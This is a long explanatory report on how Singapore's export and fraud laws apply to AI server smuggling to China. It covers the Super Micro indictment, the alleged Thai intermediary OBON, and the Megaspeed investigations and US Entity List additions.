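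In practice the government copies other lists. Singapore Customs' *Updates to the Strategic Goods (Control) Order* (2025) explains that the military part comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology. The dual-use part comes from the European Union's list, which combines the controls of Wassenaar and three similar groups that cover nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles. The current version took effect on 1 December 2025 and has 149 categories, according to *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (Feroz, 2025).

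| Activity | Meaning | When listed goods need a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Taking goods out of Singapore, except in transshipment or transit | Always |
| Transshipment | Unloading goods and sending them on, under a single transport document with no consignee in Singapore | If they are on a shorter list of sensitive goods, move between free trade zones, or stay in a zone more than 21 days (arriving by air) or 45 days (by sea) |
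| Transit | Goods stay on the ship or plane that brought them | If they are on a similar shorter list, or stay beyond the same time limits |

Under these definitions, a server delivered to a Singapore company and then trucked to Malaysia is an export, not a transshipment. If a Singapore office orders a server that flies directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, nobody has exported it from Singapore. The office may have brokered the sale, but brokers have to register only if they deal in certain arms, ammunition and explosives.

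A first offender who exports listed goods without a permit faces up to two years in prison, a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, or both. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* describes a case in which a court fined a freight forwarder that had exported military electronic connectors without a permit and declared them as ordinary ones.

Goods not on the list can still need a permit under the Act's catch-all control. It applies if customs has notified the exporter, or the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods are likely to be used in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles able to deliver them. Other military uses do not trigger it. The control would cover an unlisted server for a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads, but not one for an army's translation software or for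 a company training a chatbot.

### Are AI servers on the list?

The United States controls AI chips and servers unilaterally, under entries 3A090 and 4A090. In a February 2025 answer published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, gave the US chip controls as an example of rules outside the multilateral regimes. Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025), which compares the 2024 and 2025 control lists, shows no changes to the category for computers.

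That does not put every AI server outside the list. The multilateral lists have long had an entry for fast computers, 4A003, which scores them on 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations need numbers that long, but AI models mostly use much shorter ones. The limit is a score of 70, and for chips like Nvidia's the score is roughly:

score = 0.3 × 64-bit speed per chip × number of chips

The speed is in trillions of operations per second. An H200 reaches about 34, so a server with eight of them scores 0.3 × 34 × 8 ≈ 82, which is over the limit. The B300, a newer Blackwell chip that is much faster at AI work, reaches only about 1.25, so a server with eight of them scores 3. On this calculation, the H200 server may need a Singapore permit when the B300 server does not.

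If that is right, anyone who trucked an H200 server from Singapore to Johor without a permit broke Singapore's export law, regardless of US rules. The police have not announced any such charge, and they have not named the models in the servers case. Fraud is probably easier to prove, and it carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to two for exporting without a permit.

### Other countries' controls

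The government's position has barely changed since Tan stated it in February 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it will investigate a company that uses deception to evade controls that the company is "subject to". A company therefore breaks Singapore law if it evades a US rule by fraud, but not necessarily if it does so openly. Tan also said that customs officers help foreign investigators, including American ones, as far as Singapore law permits.

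Since then the government has issued guidance to traders. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued with the trade ministry in April, advised companies to check their customers and end users and watch for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes. It created no new offense. Singapore Customs' *Advisory* (2025), issued that October, has more practical effect. It tells traders to state the brand, model, manufacturer and end use of their goods in permit applications, and not to use generic descriptions. "Computer components", the label on the servers that Malaysian officers seized in June 2026, would be too generic. The circular also says the authorities will act against misdeclaration.

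The US license requirement of November 2026 also covers transfers within Singapore (CNA, *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*, 2026). On 16 November, the Singapore government repeated that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then said that Singapore could help the United States check how AI chips there are used (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Such help would assist American officials in enforcing the US rule, but it would not make breaking that rule a crime in Singapore.

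### Fraud by false representation

Section 424B of the Penal Code is a recent offense that lawmakers wrote without chips in mind. Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023), a law firm's note, traces it to frauds such as the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, by banks that submitted false figures. A great many contracts depended on Libor, but it was hard to identify a particular person who had relied on a false figure and lost money. Unlike Singapore's older cheating offenses, Section 424B does not require a deceived victim.

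It came into force on 28 July 2023, less than four months before the first of the alleged lies to server makers. A person commits the offense by doing any of three things "fraudulently or dishonestly":

- making a false representation;
- failing to disclose information that the person has a legal duty to disclose;
- abusing a position in which the person is expected to safeguard someone else's financial interests.

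Section 424B covers fraud connected with contracts for goods or services, and section 424A covers other fraud. The charges in the servers case rely on the first of the three acts. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the defendant made a false statement and did so fraudulently or dishonestly. Broadly, "fraudulently" means intending to deceive someone for an advantage, and "dishonestly" means intending a wrongful gain or loss.

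Prosecutors do not have to prove that the statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the person who received it. The lie could be a crime even if Dell would have sold the same servers to a buyer who told the truth. Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the supplier lost money or believed the statement. A buyer would not automatically escape liability because a salesperson privately guessed the truth, but if both sides knew the form was false, the buyer could argue that there was no intent to deceive.

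The offense lies in the statement, so the number of charges need not match the number of machines. The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud* reported that two of the Aperia executives at first faced one charge per supplier.

### Four sellers

Suppose four sellers each send a server with eight B300 chips to an ordinary technology company in Shenzhen, without a US license. US rules control these servers but, on the calculation above, they are not on Singapore's list.

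| Seller | Singapore law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the server maker that the machine will stay in the seller's own data center | Fraud under section 424B | False statement and unlicensed re-export |
| Buys the machine second-hand in Singapore and promises nothing | Normally no offense | Unlicensed re-export |
| Truthfully tells the server maker that the buyer is in Shenzhen | No offense | Unlicensed export or re-export, if the sale goes ahead |
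| Sends the machine from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Singapore's port | Normally no offense | Unlicensed re-export |

These breaches of US rules can bring civil penalties, and they are crimes if the seller acted willfully.

The first seller's guilt depends on what the seller intended when making the statement. A seller who had already lined up the Shenzhen buyer lied. But if the seller meant to run the server and accepted an offer from Shenzhen six months later, the statement was true when made. Reselling the server might then breach the contract with the server maker and would breach US rules, but it would not be fraud under section 424B unless the seller told a further lie. Prosecutors would therefore look for emails, deposits or resale contracts that predate the order.

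The second seller has made no representation, and a buyer in an ordinary second-hand sale has no general duty to tell the previous owner what will happen to the goods. But buying the server could be money laundering if the second seller had reasonable grounds to believe that the previous owner got it by fraud. In November 2026, prosecutors charged Superphi and NJ Global Financial with money laundering over servers they had bought from Aperia International. The second seller also has to describe the server and its end use to customs when exporting it, and giving a false answer is an offense.

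The third seller, who tells the server maker the truth, cannot be punished in Singapore even if the maker agrees to the sale. But telling the truth is the least useful method for a smuggler, because a maker that knows the buyer is Chinese should refuse to ship without a license. The US rules therefore give smugglers a reason to lie, and Singapore can punish them for lying, so the two laws work together better than their separate texts suggest. They stop working together once a server reaches someone whom nobody asks about the end user, because that person can resell it without lying.

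In the fourth case, the crate changes planes under a single airway bill and has no consignee in Singapore, so it needs no strategic goods permit. Even a listed server could usually pass through without one if it stayed in one free trade zone for no more than 21 days and was not on the shorter list. If the sender lied to a server maker in Taiwan, Singapore prosecutors would probably struggle to connect that lie to Singapore. A crate bound for North Korea would be treated differently, because Singapore bans all commercial trade with that country, including transshipment, under United Nations sanctions.

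### Criticism and the government's reply

American officials want tighter control of the trade itself. The Diplomat's *Singapore's Extra Large Order of Chips* (2025) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised concerns with Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, about the unrestricted sale of high-end chips, "not just to Singapore, but generally". In Singapore, opposition member of parliament Jamus Lim asked the government in February 2025 to explain its stance on re-exports of these chips since 2023, and how it would repair any damage to the country's credibility and its ties with the United States.

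Both sellers' servers reach the same buyer in Shenzhen, but only the first seller has committed fraud. A smuggler can exploit this gap by having one company make the promise and another export the servers. Prosecutors must then prove what the second company knew about the first.

The government replies that its rules must be the same for every trading partner. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan has pointed out that 200 countries could each issue controls, and China already has unilateral export controls of its own, on rare earths for example. If Singapore punished companies for breaking the American rules, it would struggle to explain to Beijing why it ignored the Chinese ones. Relying on multilateral lists allows Singapore, a small state that depends on trade with both countries, to stay neutral.

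This reply is weak because the multilateral groups are unlikely to agree on AI chips. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. The groups also do not bind Singapore, which adopts Wassenaar's list without being a member. Singapore could add AI servers to its own list by ministerial order and require a permit regardless of the country of origin. Malaysia has done something close to this through a directive from its trade ministry, MITI (2025), that uses the American performance formula. Singapore's objection to enforcing foreign law is a good argument against copying the US headquarters test, but a much weaker one against asking every exporter of an AI server to state the server's destination.

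The new US license requirement may narrow the gap without any change to Singapore law. Most Singapore buyers can now lawfully get a controlled server only if someone applies for a license, and the applicant has to state who will use the server. A buyer who gives the supplier a false answer for the application risks a charge under section 424B.

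## The Super Micro indictment

An indictment unsealed in New York on 19 March 2026 accuses Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men of conspiring to send the company's servers to China through a firm in Southeast Asia. The charges in Singapore concern what the accused told server makers, but in this case, the largest American one, prosecutors also say where the servers went. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and one of the other two defendants, has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges.

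### The alleged route

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarized the indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw, 71, was Super Micro's senior vice president for business development and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe Sun, 44, as an outside broker and "fixer".

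Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment only as "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.

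The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A local buyer in most of Southeast Asia needed no US license for them at the time, but servers bound for China needed one from the moment they left the United States. Prosecutors say neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had one.

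In March, prosecutors charged each defendant with conspiring to violate the export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors do not have to trace every server to a building in China.

### What the two dollar figures measure

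Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. They say that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers were diverted there. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology.

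| | Purchases by Company-1 | Diverted in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | About $2.5 billion | At least $510 million |
| Eight-chip servers, at $270,000 each | About 9,300 | About 1,900 |
| Chips | About 74,000 | About 15,000 |

If every server that Company-1 bought went to China, the company would account for about 16 per cent of the chips smuggled there by all routes in those two years, based on Epoch AI's central estimate.

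The number of servers is less certain than the dollar amounts, because B200 machines cost more than older ones. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), James Barnacle of the FBI refers to "hundreds of servers", but the New York prosecutors' version of the same statement has "significant quantities" instead. Hundreds is probably too low, because if $510 million bought fewer than 1,000 servers, each cost more than half a million dollars.

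The three weeks in spring 2025 ended just as the diffusion rule was due to take effect, on 15 May. Legitimate buyers were also rushing to meet that deadline.

### Audits, holds and replica servers

Company-1's orders grew quickly enough to worry Super Micro's compliance staff. The table follows the account of the indictment in The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report. It adds the December inspection from the prosecutors' release and the summary of the indictment.

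| Date | Check or hold | What happened, allegedly |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments | Shipments later resume |
| April 2025 | Super Micro pauses shipments again | It soon lifts the pause |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits Company-1's warehouses | Auditors are shown replicas |
| Days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 | The hold is still in force in March 2026 |
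| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspects a warehouse | Sun and a broker set up replicas again |

The replicas looked like Super Micro's servers but did not work. Prosecutors say that after the real servers had left for China, the defendants put thousands of replicas in places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Before the December visit, Sun and the broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and packed them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and the broker. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce Department officer, according to the indictment. Prosecutors call this an "attempt to pass" the inspection and do not say whether the officer was deceived.

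The defendants also allegedly tried to influence the audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers it was buying. Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment during the August visit.

### What an inspection can establish

Counting boxes and reading serial numbers confirms only that the boxes and labels are present. Opening the boxes helps only if the inspector can tell a good replica from a real server. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed a non-working replica, and a real server can report its serial number electronically. This takes electricity and time, which may not be available during a warehouse visit. A warehouse full of boxed servers is not suspicious in itself, since the buyer's data center may be unfinished.

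Electricity would have been a better test of the story. At 10 kilowatts each, 9,300 servers need about 93 MW, nearly a fifth of the data center capacity running in Johor in mid-2025. Few companies could power that many machines, and a power supplier or landlord could have told an auditor whether Company-1 was one of them. The alleged false leases suggest the defendants recognized this risk.

Timing also limits inspections, since an inspector who finds every machine working can vouch only for that day. According to prosecutors, $510 million worth of servers went to China in about three weeks, while the audits were months apart. When the Commerce Department inspected in December, shipments had already been on hold since August. The visit could produce evidence for a prosecution, but it was too late to keep the servers out of China.

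Visits by the seller are also weak checks because the seller's staff may want the sale to go ahead. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including employees of Nvidia and Super Micro. According to a prosecutors' document cited by PBS, company staff must make on-site checks for orders of more than eight high-end servers. The defendants allegedly faked inspections and forged documents to send 130 servers with B300 chips to China through Japan and Indonesia, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026). If so, the rule failed because insiders helped evade it. Chen (2026) reported in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that Nvidia was already tightening its server checks.

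The Next Web (2026) argues that stricter measures of this kind, such as more audits after delivery and technology that verifies a chip's location, would have made the alleged scheme more expensive without cleanly catching it. That seems right about audits but perhaps too pessimistic about location checks. A replica has no working chip to respond to a check, so the seller would at least have noticed that thousands of servers never responded.

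### OBON and the response in Thailand

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Company-1 was OBON Corp., based in Bangkok, citing anonymous sources familiar with the matter. The sources also said that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers. The US Attorney's Office and BIS declined to comment, and US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

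Bloomberg also compared the indictment with import records from a data platform. OBON's imports under the code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of Super Micro's pause in October 2024, then climbed in April and May 2025. The climb is weak evidence because of the May deadline, but the earlier fall is stronger evidence because Super Micro had paused shipments to that one customer. The records support the identification but do not prove it, and they do not show where the servers went after Thailand.

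Bloomberg could find no public reply from OBON. The phone number on OBON's website was disconnected, nobody answered an email, and building staff turned away a reporter who visited its registered address.

Siam AI, a better-known Thai company, grew out of OBON, and Ratanaphon Wongnapachant has been chief executive of both. Siam AI is an Nvidia partner and promotes itself as Thailand's national AI cloud. Ratanaphon said he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI and could not comment on the suspicions about OBON. He said Siam AI was not involved and imported chips for its own use. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of the company's server suppliers. If OBON is Company-1, some of the $2.5 billion worth of servers may therefore have stayed in Thailand lawfully.

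A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg. The Next Web reported on 8 May that the authorities had said nothing publicly about cooperating with the US investigation, although the digital ministry had previously said it expected partner companies to follow export rules. Thailand's Board of Investment has also announced a partnership with the Customs Department to stop companies from smuggling chips to China through the country. The Nation Thailand attributes the move to "unconfirmed reports" about companies re-exporting Nvidia chips and does not name OBON in its explanation. The US has acted more directly by requiring individual licenses for high-end chips sent to Thailand from 19 November 2026, according to *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (Thailand Business News, 2026).

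### One guilty plea and a trial in March

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty at first, Tom's Hardware reported, and Judge Edgardo Ramos set a trial date of 2 November 2026. On 8 October 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty to the three conspiracy counts in the March indictment and a fourth count of conspiring to obstruct justice. Accounts of Sun's "conviction" refer to this plea, since no jury has tried him. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

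The plea is much better evidence of diversion than the indictment alone, because Sun has admitted helping to send the servers to China. It does not establish what Liaw knew or how much of the $2.5 billion was diverted. A defendant with a plea deal also has a reason to accept the prosecutors' account. Sun may testify at Liaw's trial. A sentencing date six months after the trial would be consistent with that, but neither Reuters' report nor Constantin's mentions an agreement to testify.

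Bloomberg wrote in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, but this is probably a mistake. The Justice Department called him a fugitive when it announced the charges, and Constantin reported in October that he had still not appeared in court, which a defendant normally has to do before entering a plea.

Liaw's trial is now due in March 2027. The court moved it after his lawyer disclosed at a June hearing that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Fortune (2026). Such a subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation against the company.

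### Super Micro's response

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. They allege that the defendants set out to deceive its compliance staff, much as Singapore prosecutors allege that buyers there lied to the company. The New York case is more awkward for Super Micro because two of the alleged deceivers were its managers and one was a director. Under American law, a company can be criminally liable for what employees do in their jobs partly for its benefit. Super Micro benefited from the sales, at least at first. Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending in June 2024 and was at one point its 11th most profitable customer.

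*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released on the day of the arrests, notes that the company was not a defendant. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw soon left the board and then the company. Chief executive Charles Liang, who founded Super Micro with Liaw and Sara Liu, wrote to stakeholders that the defendants had deceived the company and broken its rules. Super Micro's independent directors opened an investigation into the alleged conduct and the wider export compliance program, with help from a law firm and a consultancy.

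Liang told investors in May that nobody at the company had been involved apart from those named in the indictment. In August the company said only that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The two statements are compatible, but the second leaves open whether former leaders or junior staff knew. Shareholders have since sued, claiming that Cenly Chen, the former chief growth officer, must have known about the sales to China (Morales, *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew about illicit*, 19 November 2026). Chen is not a defendant in the criminal case.

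## The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips and has units in Malaysia and Thailand. It was the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company, and Singapore police are conducting another. On 23 November 2026 the US government moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Neither country's prosecutors had announced charges against Megaspeed by early December. The case became world news in November because of a past relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

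Reports about Megaspeed tend to mix two suspicions. One is that chips left the data centers where Megaspeed was supposed to keep them and went to China, which would be diversion. The other is that Megaspeed rented out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which US rules largely allowed until 19 November 2026. A rental contract with a Chinese company is therefore poor evidence of diversion.

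### Three owners in one year

According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It took its present name in March 2023, when ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is Alice Huang's Chinese name. In November 2023, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became the sole owner. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

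Thairath Online, a Thai news site that summarized a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation, adds that Alice Huang controlled Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, and that Tan owned the company that bought Megaspeed. Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale. A photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, places the appointment four days after Megaspeed's creation, but the company was already eight years old.

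The headquarters test took effect in the same month as the sale to Swiftdata. Any seller that looked up Megaspeed would have found a Singaporean parent with a Singaporean director. The sale may have been planned with the new rule in mind, but the timing only suggests this, because 7Road had already sold Megaspeed eight months earlier.

Alice Huang seems to have kept running Megaspeed for well over a year after selling it. Liang reports that Huang was a director and managing director only from March to November 2023, but US officials refer to Huang as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says Huang left on 30 August 2025. A Chinese chief executive does not make a Singapore company Chinese under the headquarters test, but the arrangement raises the question of who ultimately owned or controlled Swiftdata. C4ADS examined the ownership records and concluded in September 2026 only that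 the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

In a letter of 13 October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton told the commerce secretary that Megaspeed was "yet another case of diversion" and that 7Road was a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Both statements go beyond the public evidence. The Straits Times described 7Road that month as a gaming company with ties to state-backed investors.

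The same newspaper found that Tan started two companies in 1996 and several more later, but most no longer exist. Reporters found no activity at Megaspeed's office in October 2025. According to Liang, they found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026. Tan's whereabouts are unclear.

### Imports and deposits

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Epoch AI equates this to at least 136,000 GPUs, and according to Thairath, more than half were Blackwell chips. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and over the next two years it imported hardware worth about 800 times that sum. (Thairath says "many thousands of times", which is too high.) The money must have come from lenders, customers or the owners.

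Some of it seems to have come from customers. According to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026), Reuters reported on 1 December 2026 on internal Megaspeed records covering 110 contracts that the company approved in 2024 and 2025. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and the best-documented customer for Megaspeed's capacity, appears often in the records. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes billions of dollars in refundable deposits involving Apex, along with agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

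Two weeks earlier, in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) had used company filings to find a financing link between the two groups. It ran from Apex to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary.

A large deposit is not suspicious in itself, because a young cloud company with almost no cash cannot buy servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars on its own, and a customer that wants the capacity may agree to pay early. But the more of a server's price the customer has paid, and the longer it has sole use of the server, the more the rental resembles a purchase.

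The Reuters records total $13.3 billion, almost three times Bloomberg's figure for imports. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) calls this the value of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware (the headline converts it to Singapore dollars). The Straits Times describes it more broadly, as contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so the same money can count more than once. If a customer paid Speedmatrix a $1 billion deposit, Speedmatrix spent it on servers, and the customer signed a $1.2 billion agreement to rent them, the files would record $3.2 billion in deals for $1 billion of hardware. About $300 million of the $13.3 billion comes from cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian units.

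At about $34,000 per GPU, $13.3 billion would buy about 390,000 GPUs. The import records don't support a number that high, and $4.6 billion remains the better estimate of what Megaspeed bought.

Megaspeed normally got its hardware from Nvidia's partners rather than from Nvidia directly. AsiaOne's headline refers to a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker whose parent group has been on the Entity List since 2023. The list restricts sales to the parent group, not purchases from a company linked to it. Still, an American official would want to know why a Singapore company bought its Nvidia servers from such a supplier when Dell and Super Micro also sell them in the region.

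### The American investigation

The US Commerce and Justice departments rarely comment on open investigations, but they issued a joint statement on Megaspeed on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). The table follows the statement's account up to the criminal investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce spots suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opens an investigation |
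| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore officers make an end-use check and interview Alice Huang |
| After the check | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List |

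The request for "indirect" sales mattered because Nvidia usually invoices server makers rather than the final customer. To answer it fully, Nvidia would have had to find out from its partners which machines they had sold to Megaspeed.

The departments did not say what the agents found in June 2025 or where they looked. Singapore officers took part, so the check probably took place in Singapore, where they have legal powers. Much of the hardware was supposed to be in other countries. Officers visiting an office in Singapore can collect documents and interview people, but they cannot verify from there whether a server is running in Johor.

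Press reports in November 2026 said that Commerce had paused its inquiry. The departments said they were publishing their timeline partly to correct "inaccurate information" in the press. They presented the case as continuous but did not mention a pause. Both accounts could be partly right, because Commerce may have had less to do after the Justice Department took over, and a Commerce official could have described that as a pause. The statement does not cover the period between the handover in mid-2025 and November 2026, when a pause would matter most.

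The government was also slower to restrict sales than in the Super Micro case, where BIS asked for a hold within days of a warehouse audit. For 17 months after Nvidia's decision, the Entity List did not stop other companies from selling to Megaspeed. Those companies did not have to follow Nvidia's private "no sell" list, and server makers might still have had Nvidia hardware they had bought earlier. Investigators sometimes prefer not to list a company they are watching because the listing would alert it, but Megaspeed knew about this investigation by June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive.

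### Singapore's inquiry

Singapore police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio. The police did not name the laws. If the case resembles the Aperia prosecutions, the most likely offense is a false statement to a supplier.

The Ministry of Home Affairs confirmed in a November 2026 statement that servers had been exported to Malaysia. It was describing the wider investigation, so it is unclear from the statement how many of those servers, if any, were Megaspeed's.

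Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke about the case in Canberra on 24 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), Wong said that the investigations and the talks with American officials were continuing, and that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around US export controls. The "conduit" remark went a little further than the government's usual position, but it did not change the law under which Singapore could charge Megaspeed.

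### Seven companies on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on 23 November 2026 that names seven companies. The table shows the countries under which BIS listed them.

| Company | Country | Relation to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The company itself |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Customer; reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary |
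| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Subsidiary |

One of the Malaysian entries may belong in Indonesia, because its name begins with "PT", the usual prefix of an Indonesian company name. Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as listed under Malaysia, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026).

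BIS gave one specific reason for all seven entries, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing hardware. It did not say that any diversion had occurred, and it named no chips, sites or unauthorized users. Liang also quotes BIS's statement that the US government has determined that the companies are "acting contrary" to American interests, but this is standard wording in these rules and not a finding of guilt.

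The government may still lack proof of diversion after two years of work, or it may have proof and be saving it for a criminal case. BIS had little to gain from alleging more than it needed, since risk is enough for a listing and a detailed accusation could help a future defendant.

The listing was unusual because BIS had added no companies since October 2025. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington research institute, warned that the list was losing value as smugglers moved on to new intermediaries. The Megaspeed entries show the same weakness on a small scale. Cheong and Liang found seven foreign subsidiaries, in five markets, in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts, but BIS listed only four. Any others that still exist are not covered automatically, because the rule extending restrictions to majority-owned affiliates is suspended until 10 January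 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Selling to one of them would still be risky, because BIS treats any dealings with a listed company as a warning sign.

Megaspeed keeps its existing servers, but they will become harder to run. It now needs a license for American spare parts and software, and should expect a refusal. It also needs a license to move its controlled servers to another country. Under the rule of 19 November, it needs a license to sell them to another company in Malaysia too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

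Megaspeed may also run short of data center space. Faisal reports that Malaysia's investment agency is advising every data center operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts goods, software and technology but not rented space. The data center developer DayOne has decided to end its ties with Megaspeed. Malaysia is also investigating Speedmatrix, and Nvidia has halted shipments to the region.

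### Alibaba's subsidiary

Apex is the only company on the list that does not belong to Megaspeed's group. BIS did not name Apex's parent in the rule, but Reuters and The Straits Times report that Alibaba owns the company. Responding as the owner, Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips covered by US restrictions, and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights and reputation.

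Alibaba's denial covers diversion, but not the deposits and capacity agreements in the Reuters records. The denial would be true if Apex had only rented servers in Southeast Asia. Alibaba had said earlier, after Bloomberg named OBON, that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its own data centers. That statement does not rule out renting servers in Megaspeed's data centers, because those are not Alibaba's own.

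The listing also does not show that BIS thinks Apex smuggled anything. If a customer's deposits paid for much of Megaspeed's purchases, BIS could reasonably have worried that the customer would find another intermediary once Megaspeed was gone. Listing Apex makes that harder, but it does not restrict Alibaba or its other subsidiaries.

### Did chips leave the declared sites?

The best reason for suspicion is still the gap between the number of GPUs Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia found, which Epoch AI estimates at about 50,000. At Megaspeed's average import price, the missing GPUs would have cost $1.7 billion. In eight-GPU servers, they would need about 63 megawatts of data center capacity, more than many operators have.

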